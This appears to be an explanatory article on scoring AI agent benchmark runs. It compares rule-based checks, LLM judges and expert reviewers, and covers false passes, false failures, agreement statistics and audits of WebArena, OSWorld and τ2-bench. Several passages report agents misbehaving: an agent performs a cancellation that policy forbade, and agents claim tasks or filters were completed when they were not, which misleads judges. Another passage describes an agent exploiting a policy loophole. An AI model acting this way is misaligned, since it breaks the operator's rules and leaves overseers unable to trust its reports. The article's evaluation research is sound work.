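# Rule-based scoring and expert review of AI agent runs, and how scoring errors change failure counts

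## How agent runs are scored and what a scoring error is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company database, that it uses to carry out tasks in many steps. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a method for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Most benchmarks use a short program to decide, but experts who review the same attempts often disagree with the result. The program may mark an attempt as failed when the agent did what the user asked, or as successful when the agent didn't complete the task properly or broke a rule. These errors carry over into any figure calculated from the scores, such as the agent's success rate or failure count.

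### What a run contains

A run is the full record of one agent's attempt at one task. Papers also call it a trajectory, a trace, a transcript or an episode. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a study of agents that use web browsers, write it as a sequence:

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Here oᵢ is what the agent observed at step i, rᵢ is the reasoning it wrote and aᵢ is the action it took. Each action produces the next observation, and oₙ is the last one. In a browser, an observation includes a screenshot, the page's code structure and its accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements.

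A run also includes the final state of the environment, which can contradict what the agent wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026, gives the example of an agent that finishes by telling the user that a flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Rule-based checks

A rule-based evaluator is fixed code that scores a run without a model's judgement. Someone defines success in advance, and the code compares the run with that definition.

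When a task requires the agent to report information, the code compares its reply with a stored answer. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and similar websites, defines three ways of doing this. Under exact_match, the reply must be identical to the stored answer, such as "Samantha Jones" for the customer with the most cancellations. Under must_include, the reply only has to contain the stored text, so if a task requires a name and an email address, the code checks for each of them anywhere in the reply. The fuzzy_match function uses a language model, GPT-4 in the original version, to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing, so a travel time of "2h58min" can match "2:58". A benchmark that uses fuzzy_match is not purely rule-based, even though its official score looks like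 the output of fixed code. *WebChoreArena* (2025) follows the same protocol but uses GPT-4o for fuzzy_match.

Rule-based graders can also mark correct numbers as wrong. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published computational results, Anthropic found that the grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% after fixes to this and other faults and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent). It is unknown how much of the gain came from fixing the matching rule.

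URL and page-state checks suit tasks that require the agent to reach or change a page. When the task is to open the merge requests assigned to the user, WebArena's code compares the browser's final address with the expected one. When the task is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the code finds the newest post, confirms from its address that it is in the "nyc" section, and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in its text. An address check works only if the agent uses a browser to reach the page. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that can get the same information through a site's programming interface without opening the page. Its developers had to replace the address check with a request that the agent return content found only on the target page.

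Other benchmarks inspect the data that the agent leaves behind. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) explains that τ2-bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service, uses code to compare the database after the conversation, along with a list of required actions, with a stored correct version. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), WorkArena checks records and fields in ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows, and OSWorld checks the state of a virtual machine and its applications after the agent stops. These state checks do not depend on the wording of a reply, but they can miss how the agent reached the state, such as when it used a forbidden shortcut to produce a correct-looking file.

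The usual check for programming tasks is a test suite. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a reported bug from a real Python project, and the agent's change passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and those that used to succeed still do. A test suite covers only the behaviour its developers thought to test.

### LLM judges and expert reviewers

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read a run and return a verdict. It normally has no stored answer, and it often receives only part of the run. Lù and colleagues gave their judges the user's goal, the agent's reasoning and actions, and either a screenshot or the accessibility tree of the final page. Im gave a judge the messages and tool calls, but cut each tool result at 600 characters and trimmed long transcripts to their beginning and end.

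In expert review, a person who knows the task domain reads the run or its product and gives a verdict. The six experts in AgentRewardBench were researchers who work on web agents. They saw all of the agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots were unclear. The two annotators in Im's study also had the airline's or retailer's policy document, but Im did not show them the stored answers or any automated verdicts.

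Rule-based scoring thus starts from the expected result but usually uses little information about the agent's steps. Judges and experts can review those steps but must work out the expected result themselves. The evidence available can change a verdict. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from 150 runs and had two LLM judges rescore them, one judge changed its verdict on 12 runs and the other on 13.

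### False failures and false passes

To measure an evaluator's errors, researchers compare its recorded verdict with a reference label, which is a verdict they treat as correct. The reference label usually comes from experts who have discussed and settled their disagreements. The comparison has four possible outcomes.

| | Reference label: success | Reference label: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded as passed** | Correct pass | False pass |
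| **Recorded as failed** | False failure | Correct failure |

A false failure is a run recorded as failed whose reference label is "success". A false pass is a run recorded as successful whose reference label is "failure".

Lù and colleagues give an example from WebArena. A user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, which is Portland. The agent replies, "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park". The stored answer is "Acadia National Park", and the task requires an exact match. Because the reply contains additional words, the code records a failure. An expert who reads the reply finds the right answer in it, so the run is a false failure.

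The recorded failure would have been fair if the question had asked for the bare name, but it did not. Dong and colleagues state that a checker should test exactly what the task statement declares. Replacing exact_match with must_include would make the Acadia run pass, because the reply contains the required string. But the looser rule would also pass an agent that listed four parks, including Acadia, without choosing one.

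Broken tasks should be counted separately. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. No agent could have passed, so a recorded failure is not evidence about the agent. It is also not a false failure, because the run did not succeed.

### Precision and recall

Most papers on this subject use terms from classification and treat success as the "positive" class, so a false pass is a false positive and a false failure is a false negative. Readers from medicine or security can easily reverse these terms, because a positive result in those fields usually means that something is wrong. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses both "false pass" and "false positive" for the same error. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) calls it "false acceptance".

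Precision is the share of recorded passes that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the evaluator recorded as passes. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so 16.2% of the recorded passes were false passes and 44.1% of the real successes were false failures.

Neither figure gives the share of recorded failures that were wrong, because that share also depends on how often agents succeed. Suppose that experts call 250 of 1,000 runs successful. (For the four agents in AgentRewardBench, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* puts the expert-labelled success rate between 17.0% and 33.0%.) With the same precision and recall, the counts would be roughly these:

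| | Real successes | Real failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded as passed** | 140 | 27 | 167 |
| **Recorded as failed** | 110 | 723 | 833 |
| **Total** | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The 110 false failures are 44% of the real successes but 13% of the recorded failures. The 27 false passes are 16% of the recorded passes, 3.6% of the real failures and 2.7% of all runs. Any of these percentages could appear in a paper as an "error rate", so readers have to check the denominator. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* divides false acceptances by the number of runs that really failed. Im's figures appear to use all runs, because the 7.0% false passes, 11.2% false failures and 81.8% agreement with the human labels for τ2-bench's own scoring add up to 100%.

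### Reliability and validity

An evaluator is reliable if it returns the same verdict each time it scores the same run, and valid if that verdict is right. The exact-match rule in the Acadia example is reliable because it rejects that reply every time.

LLM judges can also be consistent but often wrong. Im had a judge score each of 2,160 τ2-bench runs twice, and the two verdicts agreed on 98.2% of them. The judge's verdict matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. That gap alone does not show which was wrong more often, but human labels on 120 of the runs, weighted to represent the full set, suggest it was the judge. The judge agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 58.4% of cases, compared with 81.8% for the benchmark's scoring.

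Researchers also have to check how well two human reviewers agree, because the reference label depends on their verdicts. Raw agreement is the share of runs on which both give the same verdict. It can look high just because one verdict is common. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 runs and call 90 of them failures. They agree on 85 failures and 5 successes, so raw agreement is 90%. But two reviewers who assigned verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 82% of runs on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

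Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For these reviewers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had called half the runs successes and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

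Dong and colleagues' two LLM judges agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71. In Im's study, the annotators' raw agreement on whether the agent had followed policy rose from 65.0% to 74.2% after they met to align their criteria, but kappa stayed at 0.306 because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which also raised chance agreement. Lù and colleagues report 89.3% raw agreement between two annotators on one agent's WebArena runs. Experts called about 42% of that agent's runs successful. If both annotators did so at that rate, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.78.

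### Failed tasks, policy violations and incidents

A failed task, a policy violation and an incident are different things, and one run can involve any combination of them. A task fails when the agent does not achieve what it should have. A policy violation is an action the agent's instructions forbade, whether or not the agent completed the task.

In one of Im's runs, an airline customer asked for a cancellation that the policy did not allow, and the agent cancelled the reservation anyway. The agent should have refused, so it both failed the task and violated the policy. An agent that gives up halfway through a permitted booking fails the task but may not break any rule. An agent that makes the right booking but skips an identity check required by the policy would still pass if the scoring only compared final bookings.

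People can sometimes disagree about whether a failed run is a scoring error. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ2-bench flight task as written after it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the user, but it develops the model, and an airline might have judged the run differently.

An incident is an event that must be recorded under a particular register or law, usually because harm occurred or nearly occurred, though the legal definitions vary. The forbidden cancellation took place in a simulation, so no passenger lost a seat, but the same action in a live booking system could qualify as an incident. Failure counts also don't convert directly into incident counts, because one run can contain several violations and one incident can involve many runs.

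## Experts and automated evaluators scoring the same runs

To measure both false failures and false passes, researchers need expert labels on runs recorded as passes and runs recorded as failures, along with the automated verdicts on those same runs. Rereading only the recorded failures, for example, can't reveal false passes. Lù and colleagues built such a dataset for web agents, and Im built a smaller one for customer-service agents. In both, the benchmarks' rules made more false failures than false passes, and most of the LLM judges did the reverse.

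### Rules and judges on web tasks

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. It took 100 tasks each from WebArena, VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images, and WorkArena++, which has multi-step office tasks in ServiceNow. Another 18 came from the simpler WorkArena and 33 from AssistantBench, where agents search real websites. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Llama 3.3 can't process images, so it did not attempt VisualWebArena. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the success rates do not describe current agents. The scoring error rates may also have changed, because they depend partly on how agents work and word their answers.

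For each run, an expert answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. Lù and colleagues set aside 196 runs for development. On the other 1,106, they compared the experts' answers with the benchmarks' own rules and with 12 LLM judges. The table gives the results for the rules and four of the judges.

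| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge, with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge, with screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge, with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, a Llama 3.3 judge that reads summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of every judge's passes were false. But every judge recognised more of the real successes than the rules did. The percentages imply about 162 errors for the rules and 156 for the GPT-4o judge, so the two were almost equally accurate. Most of the rules' errors (130) were false failures, while most of the judge's (106) were false passes.

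The rules' accuracy also varied a lot between benchmarks. On WorkArena they made no false passes and recognised 91.9% of the real successes. On WorkArena++, which uses the same platform for longer tasks, recall fell to 38.5%. The rules did worst on AssistantBench, with 25.0% precision and 12.5% recall, but the experts found only about eight successes there, so one or two runs would change those figures considerably.

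### Effects on the ranking of agents

In AgentRewardBench, the rules missed a larger share of some agents' successes than of others'. If the shares had been equal, the success rates would have been too low, but the ranking of the agents would usually have stayed the same.

| Agent | Success rate: experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 20.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 16.3% | 35.3% |
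| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 19.5% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.0% | 13.3% | 17.5% |

The rules gave GPT-4o a success rate almost half lower than the experts did, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's by only about an eighth. As a result, the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, even though the experts put it nine points behind. The rates do not explain why the rules missed more of GPT-4o's successes, but a difference in how the two agents worded their answers could alone account for it.

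The GPT-4o judge overestimated every agent's overall success rate but ranked the agents in the same order as the experts. That order does not hold on individual benchmarks. Each cell in the next table gives GPT-4o's success rate, then Qwen2.5-VL's.

| Benchmark | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 42.3% / 33.3% | 25.6% / 29.5% | 50.0% / 52.6% |
| VisualWebArena | 35.9% / 21.7% | 17.4% / 17.4% | 47.8% / 34.8% |
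| WorkArena++ | 18.4% / 13.8% | 4.6% / 11.5% | 11.5% / 14.9% |

On WebArena and WorkArena++, the judge ranked the two agents in the wrong order, as the rules did. It got the overall order right mainly because the GPT-4o agent had a 13-point lead on VisualWebArena. The totals show no sign that the GPT-4o judge favoured the GPT-4o agent, although researchers have found that language models tend to favour their own output. The judge added 4.0 points to the GPT-4o agent's success rate and 9.4 points to Qwen2.5-VL's.

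### A forbidden cancellation

Web benchmarks rarely include rules about what an agent must not do. τ2-bench does, because its simulated airline and retailer each have a written policy that the agent must follow when it changes the company's database. Im had agents based on two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempt 90 of its tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times under four safeguard settings, which ranged from no safeguard to one that could block a database change. This produced 2,160 runs, and each run received four automated verdicts:

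- Native scoring is the benchmark's own check against a stored correct version.
- An LLM judge reads the transcript without the stored version or the policy.
- A policy-aware judge uses the same model and prompt but also receives the policy.
- The boundary evaluator is a short piece of fixed code that compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

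The forbidden cancellation from the previous section shows how the verdicts can differ. The agent, which used GPT-4.1 mini with no safeguards switched on, called the cancel_reservation tool without ever establishing that the customer met the policy's conditions for a cancellation. The database recorded the cancellation, and the conversation ended politely.

Native scoring recorded a failure because the final database differed from the stored version. The LLM judge passed the run. The boundary evaluator labelled it a "premature commitment", its term for a change to the database in a task that called for none. Only the boundary evaluator identified the type of failure. A reader who saw only the native score couldn't tell this run from one in which the agent gave up on a permitted booking.

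With the safeguards off, the boundary evaluator found forbidden changes of this kind in 60 of 540 runs, or 11.1%. Of these, 58 were among the 300 airline runs and 2 were among the 240 retail runs. Im suggests the tasks explain the gap, because the airline tasks tempt the agent to break the policy, while few of the retail tasks require a refusal.

### Agreement with human labels on τ2-bench

Native scoring failed 1,007 of the 2,160 runs, and the LLM judge passed 929 of those. The judge failed only 17 runs that native scoring passed.

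Im and a colleague answered three questions about each of the 120 runs with human labels. The task question was whether the agent correctly handled a legitimate request or properly refused an illegitimate one. The policy question was whether the agent complied with the policy, judged by the state at the end of the conversation. The commitment question was whether the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise. Im chose the runs to cover different domains, safeguard settings and patterns of disagreement.

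The table compares the evaluators with the labels. The first three columns are weighted percentages for the task question, and the last two are plain counts. The 11 forbidden changes are the ones the annotators confirmed, and the 55 correct runs are the ones they approved on all three questions. All the judges in the table received complete transcripts. The GPT-4.1 mini judge received shortened transcripts in the main experiment, but giving it the full text raised its agreement only from 58.4% to 60.4%.

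| Evaluator | Agreement | False passes | False failures | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 | 9 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge | 60.4% | 38.5% | 1.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge with policy | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 judge | 61.7% | 33.1% | 5.3% | 9 | 4 |
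| GPT-4.1 judge with policy | 61.5% | 34.0% | 4.4% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 73.7% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with policy | 58.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0 | 40 |

The error columns are shares of all runs, so they understate how lenient the weaker judges were. According to the weighted labels, the agent failed the task in about 43% of runs. The GPT-4.1 mini judge wrongly passed 38.5% of all runs, or roughly nine in ten of the runs it should have failed. Native scoring passed about one in six of the runs it should have failed.

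### Stronger judges and the policy document

The GPT-4.1 mini judge passed 10 of 11 forbidden changes without the policy and all 11 when Im supplied it, so not knowing the policy does not seem to explain its errors. The larger GPT-4.1 did little better, passing 9 without the policy and 10 with it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model from OpenAI, passed 6 of the 11 runs with forbidden changes when it judged without the policy, and its errors were almost evenly split between false passes and false failures. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 correct runs. The 11 correct failures are therefore weak evidence that it applied the policy correctly, since a judge that failed every run would also fail those 11.

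Part of this strictness may come from a difference in standards. The annotators had agreed that an agent complied with the policy if it corrected a mistake before the conversation ended, so a judge that penalised the original mistake would fail a run they considered correct. The counts don't show how many of the 40 runs fit this description.

The boundary evaluator also caught all 11, and it failed only 2 correct runs. Its perfect score on the 11 follows from how Im selected them. A run counted as a confirmed forbidden change only if the annotators judged the commitment wrong and the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, and the boundary evaluator tests for that second condition. It missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the annotators found a wrong commitment. In 25 of those 29, the task did call for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong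 time.

No evaluator did well on policy compliance. The four automated verdicts from the main experiment agreed with the annotators on between 59.5% and 67.2% of runs. A rule that always answered "compliant" would have agreed with them on 68.8%. The annotators often disagreed with each other on this question, so low scores may partly reflect uncertain labels.

### Why rules reject and judges accept

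An agent passes a rule-based check only if it reaches an outcome that the rule's developer wrote down. Most realistic tasks can be completed in many other ways, and an agent that succeeds in one of those ways gets a false failure. A false pass is harder to produce because the agent has to match the expected answer or database state without doing the task properly, and most mistakes leave a wrong state.

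Results on desktop tasks fit this explanation. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a review of runs by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The review found no false passes, but two annotators found 37 and 35 false failures, with 34 runs on both lists. In one false failure, the agent had used shell commands, but the test script was written for work done through the graphical interface.

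LLM judges have no list of accepted outcomes, so they rely on the record of the run, much of which the agent wrote. Lù and colleagues describe a run in which a user wanted the product page for the item in the second row and second column. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one. The GPT-4o judge repeated this claim and passed the run. In another run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then stated that the filter was in place, and the judge accepted that statement.

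In other false passes, the judge had the necessary evidence but overlooked part of the task. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge described this as a purchase. Another user asked for the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent got the time on screen but reported that the task was impossible. The judge noted that the time was visible and passed the run, although the user never received an answer.

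Well-written text can lead a judge to pass a failed run. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* describes runs in which the agent verifies the customer's identity, explains its plan and closes with a polished confirmation, although the booking itself returned an error. The researchers used labelled runs to rewrite a judge's instructions, and the share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. That drop amounted to only three runs, and the reference label was the benchmark's rule-based score, not an expert's verdict. If the rules wrongly reject a run and the judge correctly passes it, the comparison counts this as a false pass by the judge. Studies that measure judges only against rules can therefore make them look more lenient than they are.

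### Judges that err towards failure

Judges do not always make more false passes than false fails. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by agents operating Android phones. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with at least two students per run. The researchers tested six judge designs on five language models and found accuracies between 76.4% and 90.9%.

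To find errors that did not depend on one evaluator design, the researchers selected the runs that at least four of five existing designs misjudged. With GPT-5 mini there were 48 such runs, 30 of them false failures and 18 false passes. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, of which 71 were false passes.

The two models' errors also had different causes. The GPT-5 mini judges often relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. They also failed to recognise unfamiliar signs of success or changes not visible on screen. The Qwen2.5-VL judges overlooked task conditions, such as the requirement that a car park be the nearest one, or accepted partly finished work. Both models sometimes passed a run because the final screen looked right.

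Qwen2.5-VL was also lenient on web tasks, where it had the highest recall in AgentRewardBench but one of the lower precisions. GPT-5 mini was strict, but most errors by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the other studies were false passes. Overall accuracy can hide such differences. On a set of Android tasks that Wang and colleagues used for training experiments, judges based on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both 88.8% accurate, but their precision was 93.7% and 80.2%, respectively.

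The same model can make opposite errors on one run. The safeguards in Im's study used GPT-4.1 mini to review each proposed database change. In one retail run, this reviewer rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly on the grounds that the conversation did not confirm that the order was still pending. The retailer's system had returned the order's status, but it began at character 950 of the message and the reviewer received only the first 800 characters of each message. The safeguard then blocked the change and ended the run. The LLM judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, passed the polite conversation even though the customer never got the change. The reviewer had to find proof that a condition was met, so missing text led to a rejection, while the judge was assessing a conversation in which nothing seemed to have gone wrong.

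In AgentRewardBench, the GPT-4o judge's errors also depended on the question. It was too lenient about success but far too strict about side effects. It flagged 91.7% of the runs in which experts saw a possible side effect, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct. Using those flags to count harmful actions would give a total many times too high.

Developers can reduce false passes by changing the evidence a judge receives. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) first have a model write separate criteria for a task, without showing it the run. For each criterion, their verifier then selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run, and these take precedence over anything the agent claimed. The verifier's developers report false-positive rates between 1% and 8% for it, compared with at least 45% for an older judge, WebVoyager,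 and at least 22% for another, WebJudge. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the verifier's design from that of model quality, because the verifier used GPT-5.2 while WebVoyager used GPT-4o and WebJudge used o4-mini.

Written criteria can also cause false failures. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often added requirements the user had never stated, then marked agents down for missing them.

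Rule-based scorers also vary in how much their errors skew toward false failures. Native scoring on τ2-bench made 1.6 false failures for every false pass, compared with about four in AgentRewardBench. For many other rule-based checks, only overall agreement with experts is known, which does not show whether the remaining verdicts were too strict or too lenient. In an audit for *SCALECUA* (2026), a training system for desktop agents in which language models write the checking code, experts agreed with 82.5% of the verdicts, close to the 81.8% for native scoring on τ2-bench.

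### Limits of the labelled samples

The most striking results on τ2-bench come from very few runs. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 runs with forbidden changes, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 23% to 83%. This interval treats the runs as independent, although runs on the same task tend to resemble each other. There are also too few labeled runs to tell whether Sol or the boundary evaluator was better. Sol's agreement on the task question was 2.9 points lower than the boundary evaluator's, with an interval from 14.0 points lower to 8.2 points higher.

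The two annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. They labelled the runs blind, which limits the risk that they favoured one evaluator, but they settled 80 of the 360 labels by discussion. When Im left those labels out, the ranking of the four main evaluators stayed the same on the task and commitment questions but changed on policy compliance.

The study covers two customer-service domains, and every agent and judge used an OpenAI model. Its tasks deliberately include requests that the agent should refuse, so the 11.1% rate of forbidden changes is not an estimate of the rate in a real airline's service.

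AgentRewardBench has many more labels and a wider range of tasks, but it reports a second annotator only for the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs. The experts also read the agents' reasoning, which misled the judges. They could check it against the screenshots and the website, but some of the agents' mistaken claims may still have influenced their labels.

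## Audits of runs that rules recorded as failures

Labelling every run takes a lot of work, so several research teams have reread only the runs that a benchmark's rules recorded as failures. Rereading these runs gives a direct estimate of the share that were wrongly recorded as failures. In three such audits of web and desktop tasks, that share ranged from about 10% to 21%. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks produced higher percentages, but they counted flawed tasks instead of wrongly scored runs.

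### 150 failed runs from five benchmarks

Dong and colleagues sampled 150 recorded failures from published runs, 93 from AgentRewardBench and 57 from three agents' attempts at OSWorld-Verified. They set a quota for each benchmark and spread the sample across agents and applications.

Each run received one of four labels: genuine failure, false failure, broken task or unclear. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs independently. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. When the two human groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled the other cases. The remaining 46 runs kept the labels the two models had agreed on, without human review.

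Twenty-three of the 150 recorded failures (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. Sixteen were false failures and seven came from broken tasks.

| Benchmark | What the rules check | Runs | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrongly scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Reply, page address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | Reply to a question about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
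| OSWorld-Verified | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | Reply, page address, page state and images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench had the same error rate for different reasons. All five WebArena errors were replies that the text matching wrongly rejected. In one, the agent looked at the top ten posts in a books forum and correctly listed the five that recommended a single book. On AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors.

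Neither WorkArena's rules nor OSWorld's depend on the wording of a reply, but OSWorld's recorded eight successful runs as failures and WorkArena's recorded none, probably because OSWorld's tasks leave more freedom. Filling in particular fields of a form has one correct result, while there are several acceptable ways to edit a document or change a computer's settings. Rules that check database records can also be wrong, and on WorkArena++ they missed most of the real successes.

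The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The 95% interval for WebArena is about 10% to 42%, and even WorkArena's true rate could be as high as 14%. The result also depends on the reviewer. Of the 104 runs that people reviewed, one human group judged 20.2% to be wrongly scored, and the other judged 13.5%. GPT-5.5's figure was also 13.5%, and Claude Sonnet's was 7.7%.

Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10, so an audit based only on text logs would probably underestimate the error rate.

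Most of the recorded failures were genuine. In the largest group, 36 of the 122 genuine failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

### Every failed run on WebArena-Lite

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed every recorded failure from four sets of runs. WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. The agent used GPT-5.5 and updated a written memory of its progress after each action. In two settings, it received a guide that described useful pages and steps without giving the answer. Each run had a limit of 15 or 25 actions.

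Reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots, the results of each action and the final reply. They could use the agent's own memory to find evidence, but not to override what the website showed. This mattered because in 7 of the 102 real failures in the best setting, the agent claimed it had finished the whole task. Ambiguous cases went to a second reviewer.

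The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Setting | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | Changed to success | Share of failures that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 actions | 49 | 116 | 9 | 7.8% |
| Memory and guide, 15 actions | 49 | 116 | 12 | 10.3% |
| Memory, 25 actions | 43 | 122 | 14 | 11.5% |
| Memory and guide, 25 actions | 51 | 114 | 12 | 10.5% |
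| Total | 192 | 468 | 47 | 10.0% |

The 47 corrections raised the success rate across all 660 runs from 29.1% to 36.2%. The corrected runs make up 10.0% of the recorded failures and 19.7% of the successes after correction.

Gan and colleagues did not count broken tasks separately, so their 10.0% is best compared with the 10.7% for false failures in the audit by Dong and colleagues. The two results are close, but the audit by Dong and colleagues covered five benchmarks, and its figure for WebArena alone was 21.7%, about twice as high. That figure comes from only 23 runs, so chance could explain much of the gap. Differences between the agents and the strict rule Gan and colleagues had for accepting corrections could also contribute.

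The 468 failures are not independent either, because the agent attempted the same 165 tasks in all four settings. One faulty rule could therefore produce up to four false failures.

The corrections also changed the apparent effect of allowing longer runs. Without the guide, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions appeared to reduce successes from 49 to 43. After review, the counts were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from scoring errors.

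### Desktop tasks and stronger agents

The review of OSWorld-Verified in *Agentic Reward Modeling* also covered a full set of runs. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent passed 55.9% of 361 tasks according to the test scripts, which leaves about 159 recorded failures. Both annotators judged 34 of these, about 21%, to be successes. When the annotators disagreed, the script's result stood, so this estimate tends to be low.

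The rate is higher than the 14.0% of false failures that Dong and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The difference may be due to chance or to the strength of the agent. *Agentic Reward Modeling* includes a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which passed only 22.4% of the tasks. The paper's accuracy figures imply that roughly 20 to 30 of this agent's 280 recorded failures were false, or 8% to 11%.

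Scoring errors tend to make up a larger share of failures as agents improve, because fewer real failures remain. The same is true of failures caused by broken tasks. Suppose 5 tasks out of 100 are broken and no agent can pass them. An agent that passes 20 tasks has 80 failures, and 5 of them (about 6%) come from broken tasks. For an agent that passes 90, the same 5 tasks account for half of its 10 failures.

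The OSWorld audit also confirmed that an LLM judge can look too lenient when it is measured against rules. The system tested in *Agentic Reward Modeling* uses a language model that can open files and run commands to check an agent's work. Its precision was 79.2% against the test scripts and 94.0% against the human labels. Most of the runs it appeared to pass wrongly were successes that the scripts had rejected.

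### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

Coding agents are now strong enough that flawed tasks make up much of what they leave unsolved on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, selected because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every problem that any of them flagged.

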